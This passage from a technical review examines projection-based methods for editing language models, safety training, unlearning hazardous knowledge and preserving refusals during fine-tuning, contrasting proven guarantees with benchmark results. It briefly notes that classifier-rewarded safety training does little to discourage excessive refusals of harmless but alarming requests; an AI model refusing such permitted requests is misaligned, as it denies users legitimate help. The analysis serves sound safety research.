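The method builds on MEMIT, an earlier technique for writing thousands of facts into a model. Both edit W_out, a matrix that acts as a memory of keys and values. To find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, the editor adds noise to the model's internal activity and checks where restoring the original activity brings back the right answer. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, this test selects layers 4 to 8. For each new fact, the editor then searches for a value vector that makes the desired answer likely. The keys of the new facts form a matrix K₁, and their value vectors form a matrix V₁.

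MEMIT chooses the update that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where V₀ = WK₀ holds the original values of the preserved facts. The first term measures how far the new facts are from their targets. The second simplifies to ‖ΔK₀‖², the total squared change on the preserved inputs. MEMIT therefore accepts some damage to old facts whenever that makes a large enough difference to the new ones.

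Fang and colleagues remove the second term and use the projector instead. Their objective is

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K_p contains the keys of facts that the editor has already changed. The middle term keeps the update small, and the last one discourages it from disturbing earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the remaining error on the new facts. The inverse always exists, because every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is at least 1.

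It is not obvious that this update satisfies the theorem, since P stands to the left of the inverse and not next to K₀. Writing M for K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ, the identity

P(MP + I)⁻¹ = (PM + I)⁻¹P

moves P to the right-hand end. Multiplying by K₀ then gives zero, as required.

For a single new fact with key k and no earlier edits, the update moves the output for k a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to its target, where s = ‖Pk‖² measures how much of the key lies outside the protected subspace. In the worked example, the key k = (1, 0, 1) has an output of 1 and s = 1. With a target of 3, the update is (0, 0, 1), which moves the output halfway to the target, to 2, and leaves the preserved outputs at 2 and 3. If k lay entirely in the protected subspace, s would be zero and the edit would do nothing.

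Earlier edits are less protected than the preserved facts, because the term ‖ΔPK_p‖² only penalizes changes to them and a later edit can still make such changes. In the example, the only free direction is the third entry, so any further edit has to alter the weight that stores the first edit. Fang and colleagues write that their solution leaves both preserved and previously updated knowledge unaffected, but their proof covers only preserved knowledge.

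The preserved sample is the 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, and the eigenvalue threshold is 0.01. P does not depend on the facts being edited, so the editor computes it once for each matrix and reuses it. Adding the projection to an existing editing program takes one line of code.

Fang and colleagues tested the method by making 2,000 edits to each of three models, 100 at a time. Many of the edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. The table compares the method's CounterFact results on Llama 3 with those of RECT, an earlier method that restrains the size of updates.

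| | Unedited | MEMIT | RECT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than the old one | 7.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 98.9% |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 10.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| Correct answer still more likely for related subjects | 89.5% | 51.6% | 61.4% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit's edits succeeded far more often than those of the other two. After 3,000 edits, the model still scored at its original level on six general language tests, while models edited with earlier methods scored close to zero after 2,000. Adding the projection to three earlier methods raised their editing scores by an average of 28% and their general scores by 43%.

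AlphaEdit also did less damage to the model's writing. One edit inserted the false claim that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania. When continuing a sentence about how to get there, the GPT2-XL model edited with MEMIT produced fragments about seas and islands. The version edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluent sentences, although it named Bari, a city in Italy, as Romania's capital. GPT2-XL is a small model from 2019 and might have made that mistake without any edits.

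The last row of the table, the most relevant to preservation, shows a loss of 21.6 percentage points. Its prompts are about subjects similar to the edited ones, so their keys probably overlap with those of the new facts. The preserved sample was random and may not have included them. On ZsRE, where the corresponding test uses unrelated questions, the score was 31.9% before the edits and 32.6% after. AlphaEdit thus protected unrelated knowledge much better than knowledge close to the edits. This fits the theorem, which does not cover keys outside the protected subspace. For safety edits, it suggests that the harmless requests most at risk are those that resemble harmful ones.

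Fang and colleagues describe their guarantee broadly, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* likewise says it keeps edits from disrupting preserved knowledge. However, the algebra in Fang and colleagues' paper covers only one matrix. Extending it to the five edited layers would require the induction, which can fail when K₀ has only one column per fact. An edit in layer 4 could then change the vectors of unrecorded tokens, and attention in layer 5 would pass those changes on to the recorded token, whose key would no longer match the one in K₀. So even with an exact null space, the published proof establishes claim (a) only for the first edited layer and does not establish claim (b).

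### Three conditions

An editor who wants to use the theorem to protect a capability during a safety edit needs three conditions to hold:

1. The preserved inputs must leave room for an edit. If they span every direction, P is zero and the theorem is true only because nothing changes. Treating directions with small eigenvalues as free creates room, but the outputs on preserved inputs are then no longer exactly the same.
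2. Training must keep updates within the allowed directions. This applies to the total change in every edited matrix, and everything that the editor does not project has to stay fixed.
3. The preserved inputs must stand for the whole capability. When a prompt produces activation vectors outside the protected subspace, the edit can change the model's answer, even if the prompt calls for exactly the skill that the editor meant to preserve.

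## Safety training that uses the projection: what was promised and measured

Researchers have used the projection to train models to refuse harmful requests, to remove hazardous knowledge from them, and to stop later training from undoing their refusals. They usually promise something close to claim (e), that a capability survives on any input that calls for it. They prove at most claim (a), so any stronger claim depends on their experiments.

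### How NSPO trains a model

Niu and colleagues call their method null-space constrained policy optimization, or NSPO. It modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a separate classifier scores how safe each answer is. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage over its group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores),

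where rᵢ is the answer's own score. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the safe answers have an advantage of +1 and the unsafe ones −1. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely.

This comparison produces a gradient G for every weight matrix, and NSPO multiplies G by the projector P before taking a step. The theorem about projected updates then applies if the step is a plain gradient step. The 11,000 training prompts are separate from the 1,000 texts used to build K₀. They come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with human safety judgements, and make up 40% of it. Using the whole dataset made almost no difference to the results. Dropping GRPO's KL penalty also saves time. On Llama 3, a training step took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with standard GRPO and 81 with neither the penalty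 nor the projection.

Niu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that NSPO "does not degrade the LLM's general capabilities". The theorem establishes only claim (a), and only for an exact null space. K₀ has a column for every token, so an induction over the layers could extend the result to claim (b) if training met the other requirements, but the paper does not include this induction. The null space they used is approximate, so claim (a) is only approximately true of the models they trained. The proof does not cover text outside the sample, so claims (d) and (e) depend entirely on measurement.

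### A descent theorem that allows no progress

A second theorem concerns safety. Niu and colleagues treat J as a loss that falls as the model becomes safer, and prove that some learning rate η > 0 gives

J(W − ηGP) ≤ J(W).

The proof is essentially the one Wang and colleagues gave for plain gradient descent in continual learning. It shows that, to first order, a small step lowers the loss by η‖GP‖².

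The theorem uses "less than or equal to", so it still holds when GP is zero and the step changes nothing. This happens when every harmful prompt produces inputs inside the protected subspace. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the preserved inputs were (1, 1) and (2, 2), a harmful prompt with the input (3, 3) would have a projected gradient of zero, so the model could learn nothing from it at that matrix.

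The projection can also make safety training very slow without stopping it. If it leaves 10% of the gradient's length, a step at the same learning rate achieves only 1% of the original first-order improvement. Niu and colleagues describe the theorem as a guarantee that safety training remains effective, but it shows only that small steps don't make the safety loss worse. How much the model can still learn under the projection has to be measured.

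### Measured safety and ability

The experiments show that the projection left enough room for safety training. Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them on seven collections of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Attack success (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
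| AdvBench | 1.36 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 2.23 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |

Both models became safer on every test, although each still complied with more than one in six of SORRY-Bench's requests. Seven tests measured the same models' general ability.

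| Score (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
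| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Qwen lost almost nothing, but Llama's scores fell on five of the seven tests. The largest drop was 2.92 points, on AlpacaEval. (The paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.67.) AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. The share of comparisons that Llama failed to win rose from 3.85% to 6.77%, an increase of about three quarters. The drop is larger than the reported uncertainty in either score, which was at most about 1 point.

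The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test closely related to the protected data, since Niu and colleagues cite the same source for AlpacaEval and for the common-sense part of the preservation set. This loss does not contradict the theorem, which covers recorded input vectors, but it is evidence against the broad promise about capabilities.

The Qwen results are good evidence for claim (d) on these tests, within the limits of the tests' size. If safety training changes about as many answers as compression does, then by the corrected version of Singh's formula, MMLU's 14,042 questions can reliably establish equality to within about 0.9 points, but GSM8K's 1,319 only to within about 3. Claim (e) also requires the model to respond correctly to harmless requests that sound alarming. None of the 14 benchmarks is designed to test this, and the training reward came from a safety classifier, which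 does little to discourage excessive refusals.

### How much of this is due to the projection?

The best evidence that the projection helps comes from a comparison with GRPO. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safer but significantly lowered their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but removed much of the safety gain. NSPO, which adds only the projection to GRPO without the penalty, largely kept both the safety gain and the general ability.

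A method without a proof can also preserve abilities well. BFPO, which trains on human judgements of both safety and helpfulness, gave Llama higher scores than NSPO did on six of the seven ability tests, including 97.20 on AlpacaEval and 78.32 on GSM8K. However, BFPO improved safety less. Attacks on HarmBench still succeeded 4.16% of the time, compared with 0.18% for NSPO. Other methods did much more harm to Llama's abilities. For example, training on pairs of safer and less safe answers lowered its GSM8K score from 75.44 to 62.55.

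Niu and colleagues also plotted the models' hidden representations (their internal activation vectors) before and after training, using t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane. On prompts about general skills, NSPO shifted Qwen's representations about as much as GRPO with the KL penalty did, and less than GRPO without it. NSPO shifted Llama's representations less than either version of GRPO did.

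They take these plots as a sign of preservation, but if claim (b) held exactly for the plotted prompts, the models' outputs on those prompts would not change at all. The hidden vectors did change, so the models no longer process general prompts in quite the same way. Some shift is unsurprising because the prompts may have been outside the preservation set and the null space was approximate. The plots cannot show how large the shift was, because t-SNE distorts distances, but they do suggest that Qwen's scores stayed stable because it tolerates small internal changes, not because there were none.

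### Changing the preserved inputs

If the preserved inputs protect a capability, the texts they come from should matter. Niu and colleagues varied the source and number of texts and the eigenvalue threshold, and reported detailed scores for Qwen. The averages below come from those scores, across six safety tests and seven ability tests.

| Setting | Mean attack success (%) | Mean ability score (%) |
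|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| Code only | 4.4 | 59.2 |
| Common sense only | 5.4 | 59.3 |
| Maths only | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| Mixture of all three | 4.5 | 59.3 |
| 512 samples | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 samples | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 samples | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 samples | 4.5 | 59.2 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
| Threshold 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |

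Niu and colleagues conclude that a mixture of sources preserves ability best, but for Qwen the mixture's lead over maths alone is about 0.01 points. The maths and code sets also did not protect their own subjects best. On GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the model protected with code scored 83.17 and the one protected with maths text scored 82.94. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the maths set gave 24.45 and the code set 24.37.

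One explanation is that maths and coding texts produce inputs that span much the same directions, so either set protects both skills. Another is that removing any large group of common directions limits the damage, whatever texts they come from. A random projector that removes the same number of directions would help distinguish between these explanations, but the ablations do not include one.

Preserving more samples should leave fewer free directions, which should protect ability better but reduce safety somewhat. Niu and colleagues report this pattern from 500 to 2,000 samples. Qwen's scores fit it only partly. Ability rose from 512 to 1,536 samples and then fell slightly, while attack success was highest at 1,024. The threshold results fit the theory better. A lower threshold protects more directions, and attack success rose steadily as the threshold fell. But a hundredfold change in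 the threshold changed the average ability score by only about 0.2 points.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. The mixture and the 1,024-sample setting have identical scores on all seven ability tests, so they are probably the same model, yet their listed attack success rates on JailbreakBench are 2% and 4%. The ALERT score for untrained Qwen is 8.62% in the main results but 3.52% in the ablations. The ablations support only the modest conclusion that NSPO worked on Qwen across a fairly wide range of settings.

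### Unlearning with a projected adapter

Unlearning is a harder test, because hazardous knowledge often overlaps with legitimate knowledge. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, combine the projection with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. Their method, NSRU, changes this to

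W + sBAP,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. Since P is part of the formula, the total change stays within the allowed directions whatever the training algorithm does to A and B.

The method is much less strict about what it protects. It records one vector for each retained example, taken from the last token of the prompt or of the whole text. From these vectors it finds at most 128 main directions, out of 4,096, and protects enough of them to cover 90% of the squared length found in those directions. If 10% of a recorded vector's squared length lies outside the protected subspace, the edit still acts on a component with about 32% of the vector's length. NSRU therefore does not prove even claim (a) for its recorded inputs. Ju and colleagues claim only that the edit has little first-order effect on inputs close to the protected subspace.

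Using NSRU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%, and average accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as genetics and college biology, fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. Removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects by 3 points. These measurements are encouraging for claim (d), including for subjects close to the target.

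The comparison with other methods is less informative because Ju and colleagues' version of RMU was probably badly tuned for this model. It lowered the MMLU score to 23.0%, which is below chance, even though they describe RMU as a method for removing hazardous knowledge while preserving general capabilities.

NSRU also trains directly on the retained examples, a form of replay, with a loss that rewards the model for still answering them correctly. An ablation measures how much this replay contributes on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained to forget some of the authors and remember the rest.

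| Version of NSRU | Overlap with correct answers about retained authors | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without projection | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without replay | 0.297 | 0.000 |

In this experiment, replay preserved more knowledge than the projection did. Removing the projection did moderate damage, but removing replay while keeping the projection destroyed most of the knowledge that the method was supposed to preserve. The protected directions came from the retained examples, so a change in the type of question cannot explain this failure. The likely causes are the approximate subspace and the use of only one token per example.

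### Projecting activations instead of weights

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's activations as it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a safety edit in the sense used here. A small network trained on human preferences estimates how good the continuation will be. At each token, the method searches for a signal that raises this estimate, projects it, and adds the result to the activations. The projection, computed from neutral prompts, removes the signal's component along their main directions.

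Dang and colleagues write that projected signals cannot alter the model's internal representations of neutral content. But the theorem about weights does not carry over to activations. A weight change Δ multiplies the input, so ΔPx is zero for every preserved x. A signal u is added to the activation vector o, and the next matrix gives

W(o + Pu) = Wo + WPu.

The last term does not depend on o, so it is just as large when o lies in the protected subspace. For example, suppose that W = (3, 1) and the preserved vector is (1, 1), so the output is 4. The signal (1, −1) is orthogonal to the preserved vector, so the projector leaves it unchanged. Adding the signal to the preserved vector gives (2, 0), which changes the output to 6.

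DNAlign therefore proves none of the five claims. Answers to neutral prompts would be protected if the signal were zero on those prompts. The method penalises large signals, which may keep them small where the model already does well, but nothing forces them to zero.

The measurements are mostly favourable. On a dataset that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, another language model rated Vicuna-7B's answers 5.36 out of 10 without DNAlign and 6.16 with it. On six harmless datasets, quality was sometimes slightly below that of the original Qwen-7B, which Dang and colleagues attribute to strict safety filtering. They measured preservation by repetition, similarity in wording to reference answers, and ratings from other models, which are weak tests of whether a model has retained factual knowledge and problem-solving ability. With the search, answering 1,000 prompts one by one took 124 minutes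 instead of 51, though in batches of ten the difference was under 2 minutes.

### Protecting refusals during other training

The projection can also be used to preserve a safe model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own task can weaken those refusals, even with harmless data. For this use, the preservation set consists of harmful prompts.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, call their version GuardSpace. It builds its projectors from the inputs that harmful prompts produce in the safe model. It then splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how strongly they respond to those prompts, and uses the 128 weakest to initialise a LoRA adapter. The rest stay frozen. The initial adapter BA contributes BAP, so the method subtracts this from the frozen weights, and the model starts out unchanged.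 After training has turned A and B into A* and B*, the matrix is

W − BAP + B*A*P,

which gives the original output WX for the recorded inputs X as long as PX = 0.

This proves claim (a) for the stored harmful prompts, if the null space is exact. Zhang and colleagues say they keep only directions with an eigenvalue of zero. Their 520 prompts could easily produce more token vectors than a matrix in Llama-2-7B has input dimensions, which might leave few or no such directions. For new harmful prompts, they say only that they expect the protection to generalise if the stored prompts are varied enough.

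They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 school maths problems and 100 harmful examples. A classifier then checked the model's answers to new malicious prompts.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| GuardSpace without projection | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2 | 26.2 |
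| Full GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projection accounts for almost all of the protection. A likely reason is that a harmful example whose inputs lie in the protected subspace has a projected gradient of zero, so training on it doesn't change the weights. The maths problems produce partly different inputs and can still change the weights. The same overlap with the protected subspace can weaken safety training under NSPO, but here it helps by keeping the model from learning from harmful examples.

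The results on new prompts are good evidence for claim (d) as applied to refusals, but they depend on the size of the preservation set. With 120 stored prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, but beyond about 220 the figure settled at 4–6%. Prompts from three different collections all worked well. A few hundred examples may be enough because refusing plainly harmful requests is much narrower than general ability.

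Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining weight changes is not enough. Let h₀ be a layer's original input, Δh the change in that input, and W₀ the original weights. Leaving out the non-linear function and the product of the two changes, the layer's output changes by about

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀.

Projection makes the second term zero for a recorded input. The first term remains if earlier layers have changed what this layer receives.

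The induction over layers closes this gap. If every earlier change is an exact projected update, Δh is zero for the stored prompts, so the first term disappears too. The argument therefore identifies a real weakness when the null space is approximate, when some earlier weights are free to change, or when the prompt is new, but it does not show that projection must fail. Peng and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total change that depends on both weight and activation changes, and conclude that an editor must constrain both. However, an upper limit shows only that constraining both is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

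The CWAC method projects updates to the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks and adds a penalty on activation changes. It chooses which changes to penalise by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a small number of active features from a very large set. About 70% of the autoencoder's training text consists of harmful prompts that the model correctly refuses. During fine-tuning, the penalty grows as the features linked to refusal move away from their original values on a sample of harmful prompts.

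The projector uses eigenvectors with small eigenvalues as well as zero ones, so claim (a) holds only approximately for the stored prompts. The penalty discourages changes but does not prevent them. Peng and colleagues report the lowest harmfulness scores among the methods they compared, across four models and several fine-tuning tasks, with little loss of accuracy on those tasks. As with GuardSpace, this is empirical evidence that supports claim (d) for refusals.

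## Projecting against gradients instead of inputs

Input-based projection keeps each edited matrix's output unchanged for every recorded input vector. This is stricter than users need, since they see only the model's final output. A second family of methods constrains that final output instead. For each preserved example, the editor computes the gradient of an output or a loss with respect to the weights and makes the update orthogonal to it. This allows a wider range of edits, but the guarantee is approximate and covers only small updates.

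### The first-order guarantee

Let θ be a single long vector containing all the model's weights, and let f(θ) be one of its outputs on a preserved example, such as the score for the correct next token. For an update d, Taylor's theorem gives

f(θ + d) = f(θ) + g·d + ½dᵀHd + higher-order terms,

where g is the gradient, g·d is its inner product with the update, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how f curves. If d is orthogonal to g, the first-order term g·d is zero. The second-order term remains, and it shrinks with the square of the update's length, so halving the update divides it by four.

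A network with two weights illustrates the guarantee and its limits. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. Let the preserved input, its correct output and both weights all equal 1. The output ab is then correct, and the loss (ab − 1)² is zero. The gradient of the output is (b, a) = (1, 1), so an editor who projects against this gradient can only change the weights along (1, −1). The loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and projecting against that gradient rules out no direction.

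| Update to (a, b) | Orthogonal to loss gradient | Orthogonal to output gradient | New output | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | No | 2.25 | 1.5625 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | Yes | No | 1.21 | 0.0441 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Every update in the table satisfies the condition on the loss gradient but still raises the loss. Input projection would rule out all of these updates, because each layer's recorded input is the number 1, which spans the layer's only input direction, so the projector is zero.

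For a single matrix, the two kinds of projection are equivalent. The gradient of the j-th output has the input x in row j and zeros elsewhere, so an update Δ orthogonal to all these gradients satisfies Δx = 0. The two differ in a deeper network. There, the gradient of a final output with respect to one matrix is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient of that final output with respect to the matrix's own output. Its inner product with Δ is δ·(Δx). Input projection makes Δx zero for each edited matrix, while gradient projection only requires these inner products to sum to zero across the edited matrices.

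### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced OGD, the best-known method of this kind. After a network learns a task, OGD stores the gradients of the network's outputs on that task's examples. During later tasks, it removes any component of each training step that lies along the stored gradients.

Full protection for n examples and c categories takes n × c gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues store 200 per task and protect only the score of the correct category. Even if that score stays the same, the network's answer can change when another category's score rises.

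They use gradients of outputs because the gradient of a loss equals the output gradients multiplied by the network's errors. If the network already gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the errors are tiny, so the example contributes almost nothing to an average over many examples.

Projecting against output gradients also keeps the second-order change in the loss negligible at a well-fitted optimum. The Hessian of the loss has two parts, one built from output gradients and one that scales with the remaining errors. The first part contributes nothing when the update is orthogonal to every output gradient, and the second is negligible because the errors are small. In the two-weight network, for example, an update of (t, −t) changes the output by t² but raises the loss by only t⁴. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) and *Zero-Forgetting CISS via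 Dual-Phase Cognitive Cascades* (2026) both use this split to analyse OGD.

In tests on handwritten digits, OGD reduced forgetting without eliminating it. One test had five tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the network had trained on all five in turn, its accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with OGD and 60.6% with ordinary training, compared with 93.2% for a network that trained on all the tasks together. In another test, where each task was a different pair of digits with its own final layer, accuracy on the first task was 98.6% with OGD and 88.2% with ordinary training.

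Farajtabar and colleagues give several reasons for the remaining forgetting. OGD does not store every gradient, the stored gradients describe the network as it was before the later training, and a high learning rate moves the weights out of the region where the approximation holds. Storing gradients is also difficult for language models because each gradient has one entry per weight. At two bytes per entry, one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, and 200 take 2.8 terabytes.

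### A no-forgetting theorem for nearly linear networks

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, found conditions under which OGD forgets nothing. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

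the inner product of the two output gradients. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, earlier researchers had shown, this kernel stays constant during training, and the network's output becomes a linear function of its weights:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

A linear function has no second-order term, so an update orthogonal to the gradient for x leaves the output for x unchanged. Once OGD has stored that gradient, every later update is orthogonal to it. The theorem therefore states that the network gives the same output for a stored training example after any number of later tasks as it did when it finished learning that example's task. To cover all the training data, the memory has to hold a gradient for every example.

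This is close to claim (b), identical outputs on the preservation set. Bennani and colleagues also derive a bound that concerns claim (d), performance on the distribution that the examples came from. With high probability, the average loss on new examples from any of the tasks is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the training error that remains because the training penalises large weight changes;
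- a complexity term that grows with each task, and grows more when the task's correct answers differ from what the network already predicts;
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of training examples rises.

The upper bound on the loss for earlier tasks is lower for OGD than for ordinary training, whose bound has an extra term for forgetting, but this does not prove that the loss itself is lower. The OGD bound also limits the total loss rather than the change in it, and it loosens with every dissimilar task, so an edit could satisfy the bound and still make the model noticeably worse.

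Real networks have finite width, so their kernels change during training. To measure how much this matters, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
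| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200, photographs of birds | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Fresh gradients helped considerably in networks with few weights per example, where the kernel should change most. In a separate test, widening the hidden layers reduced forgetting on the stored examples, as the theorem predicts. But on CIFAR-100 and CUB200, OGD forgot a great deal whether or not its gradients were fresh, so outdated gradients cannot be the main cause there. The theorem doesn't cover examples outside the memory, which probably account for much of the forgetting.

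### Why forgetting is mostly second-order

A network that has finished learning a task is near a minimum of that task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) concludes that forgetting then depends on the second-order term ½dᵀHd, where H is now the Hessian of the old loss. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) adds that if a quadratic approximation is accurate, preventing forgetting requires keeping updates in directions where the average old loss is flat.

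Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the inventors of CWAC, tested this directly in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained three kinds of image network on one group of CIFAR-100 categories and then on another, and compared the actual rise in loss on the first group with its first- and second-order approximations. The first-order term explained little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement. The second-order term captured most of the rise early in training on the second group. Higher-order terms also contributed later.

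The size of the second-order term is surprising. Large networks have very few directions of high curvature, in which a small step raises the old loss sharply, so a random update would almost entirely miss them. Yet nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. Peng and colleagues measure this alignment with a ratio α, the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature along random directions. Near a minimum,

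forgetting ≈ ½ × α × (length of update)² × (average curvature).

A random update has α = 1. In the experiments, α was around 1,000, so forgetting was roughly a thousand times greater than a random update of the same length would cause. Strong alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the two datasets cannot fully explain it.

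Their explanation is that training leaves the weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Signals from both tasks pass through these matrices, which pushes the new gradients and the old high-curvature directions into the same small subspace. They prove this for the first step of new training in linear networks, when the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. The explanation is still a conjecture for ordinary networks.

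Peng and colleagues find that input projection, used in methods such as Adam-NSCL and GPM, also steers updates away from high-curvature directions, lowering α from about 1,000 to about 100. These methods are usually said to work by avoiding the old gradients, but those gradients account for little of the forgetting. The remaining alignment comes from the error signals passed backwards through the network, so their addition, backGP, projects each update on the output side of the matrix as well. With Adam-NSCL and a training penalty that makes new tasks easier to learn, backGP cut the average drop on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks from 8.4 points to 1.4 and raised final accuracy from 82.0% to 86.6%. An exact input projection would leave no alignment to remove for recorded inputs, so this large improvement also indicates that these networks were far from meeting the conditions of the exact proof.

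According to the analysis, methods that project only against loss gradients target only the smaller part of forgetting. However, the analysis assumes that the old loss is at a minimum. A language model's loss usually has a sizeable gradient on a reference set it did not train on, so the first-order term could matter more for safety edits than it did in these experiments.

Any approximate protection also has a limit. *PLATE* (2026) proves that if the allowed updates can change old outputs even slightly to first order, some allowed direction raises the old loss by an amount proportional to the square of the step length and the square of the outputs' sensitivity to the update. Training may not take this worst-case direction, but the alignment results are a reason not to assume that training moves in random directions.

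### OGPSA

Sun and colleagues, who treat safety training as continual learning, project against loss gradients in a method called OGPSA, for Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment. It works as follows:

1. The editor chooses a few small reference sets, each standing for one general ability. The main experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers, from the UltraFeedback dataset, and 200 of truthful answers, from HaluEval.
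2. The program computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch from each reference set. It turns these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix U, and drops any gradient that adds almost no new direction.
3. At each training step, it replaces the safety gradient g with g − UUᵀg and updates the weights with the result.
4. It recomputes the reference gradients every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

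Sun and colleagues prove that this direction lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. They call the theorem a local statement about the chosen losses, not "a global guarantee" that the model will keep its performance on every measure of capability. Even the local result holds only approximately in practice, because the gradients come from small batches and go out of date between refreshes.

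They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair, here a refusal over an unsafe answer. Higher is better in every row.

| Score (%) | Qwen before | Qwen, SFT and DPO | Qwen, with OGPSA | Llama before | Llama, SFT and DPO | Llama, with OGPSA |
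|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe requests only | 65.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| WildChat (toxic chats) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Stereotype | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |
| StrongReject (jailbreaks) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
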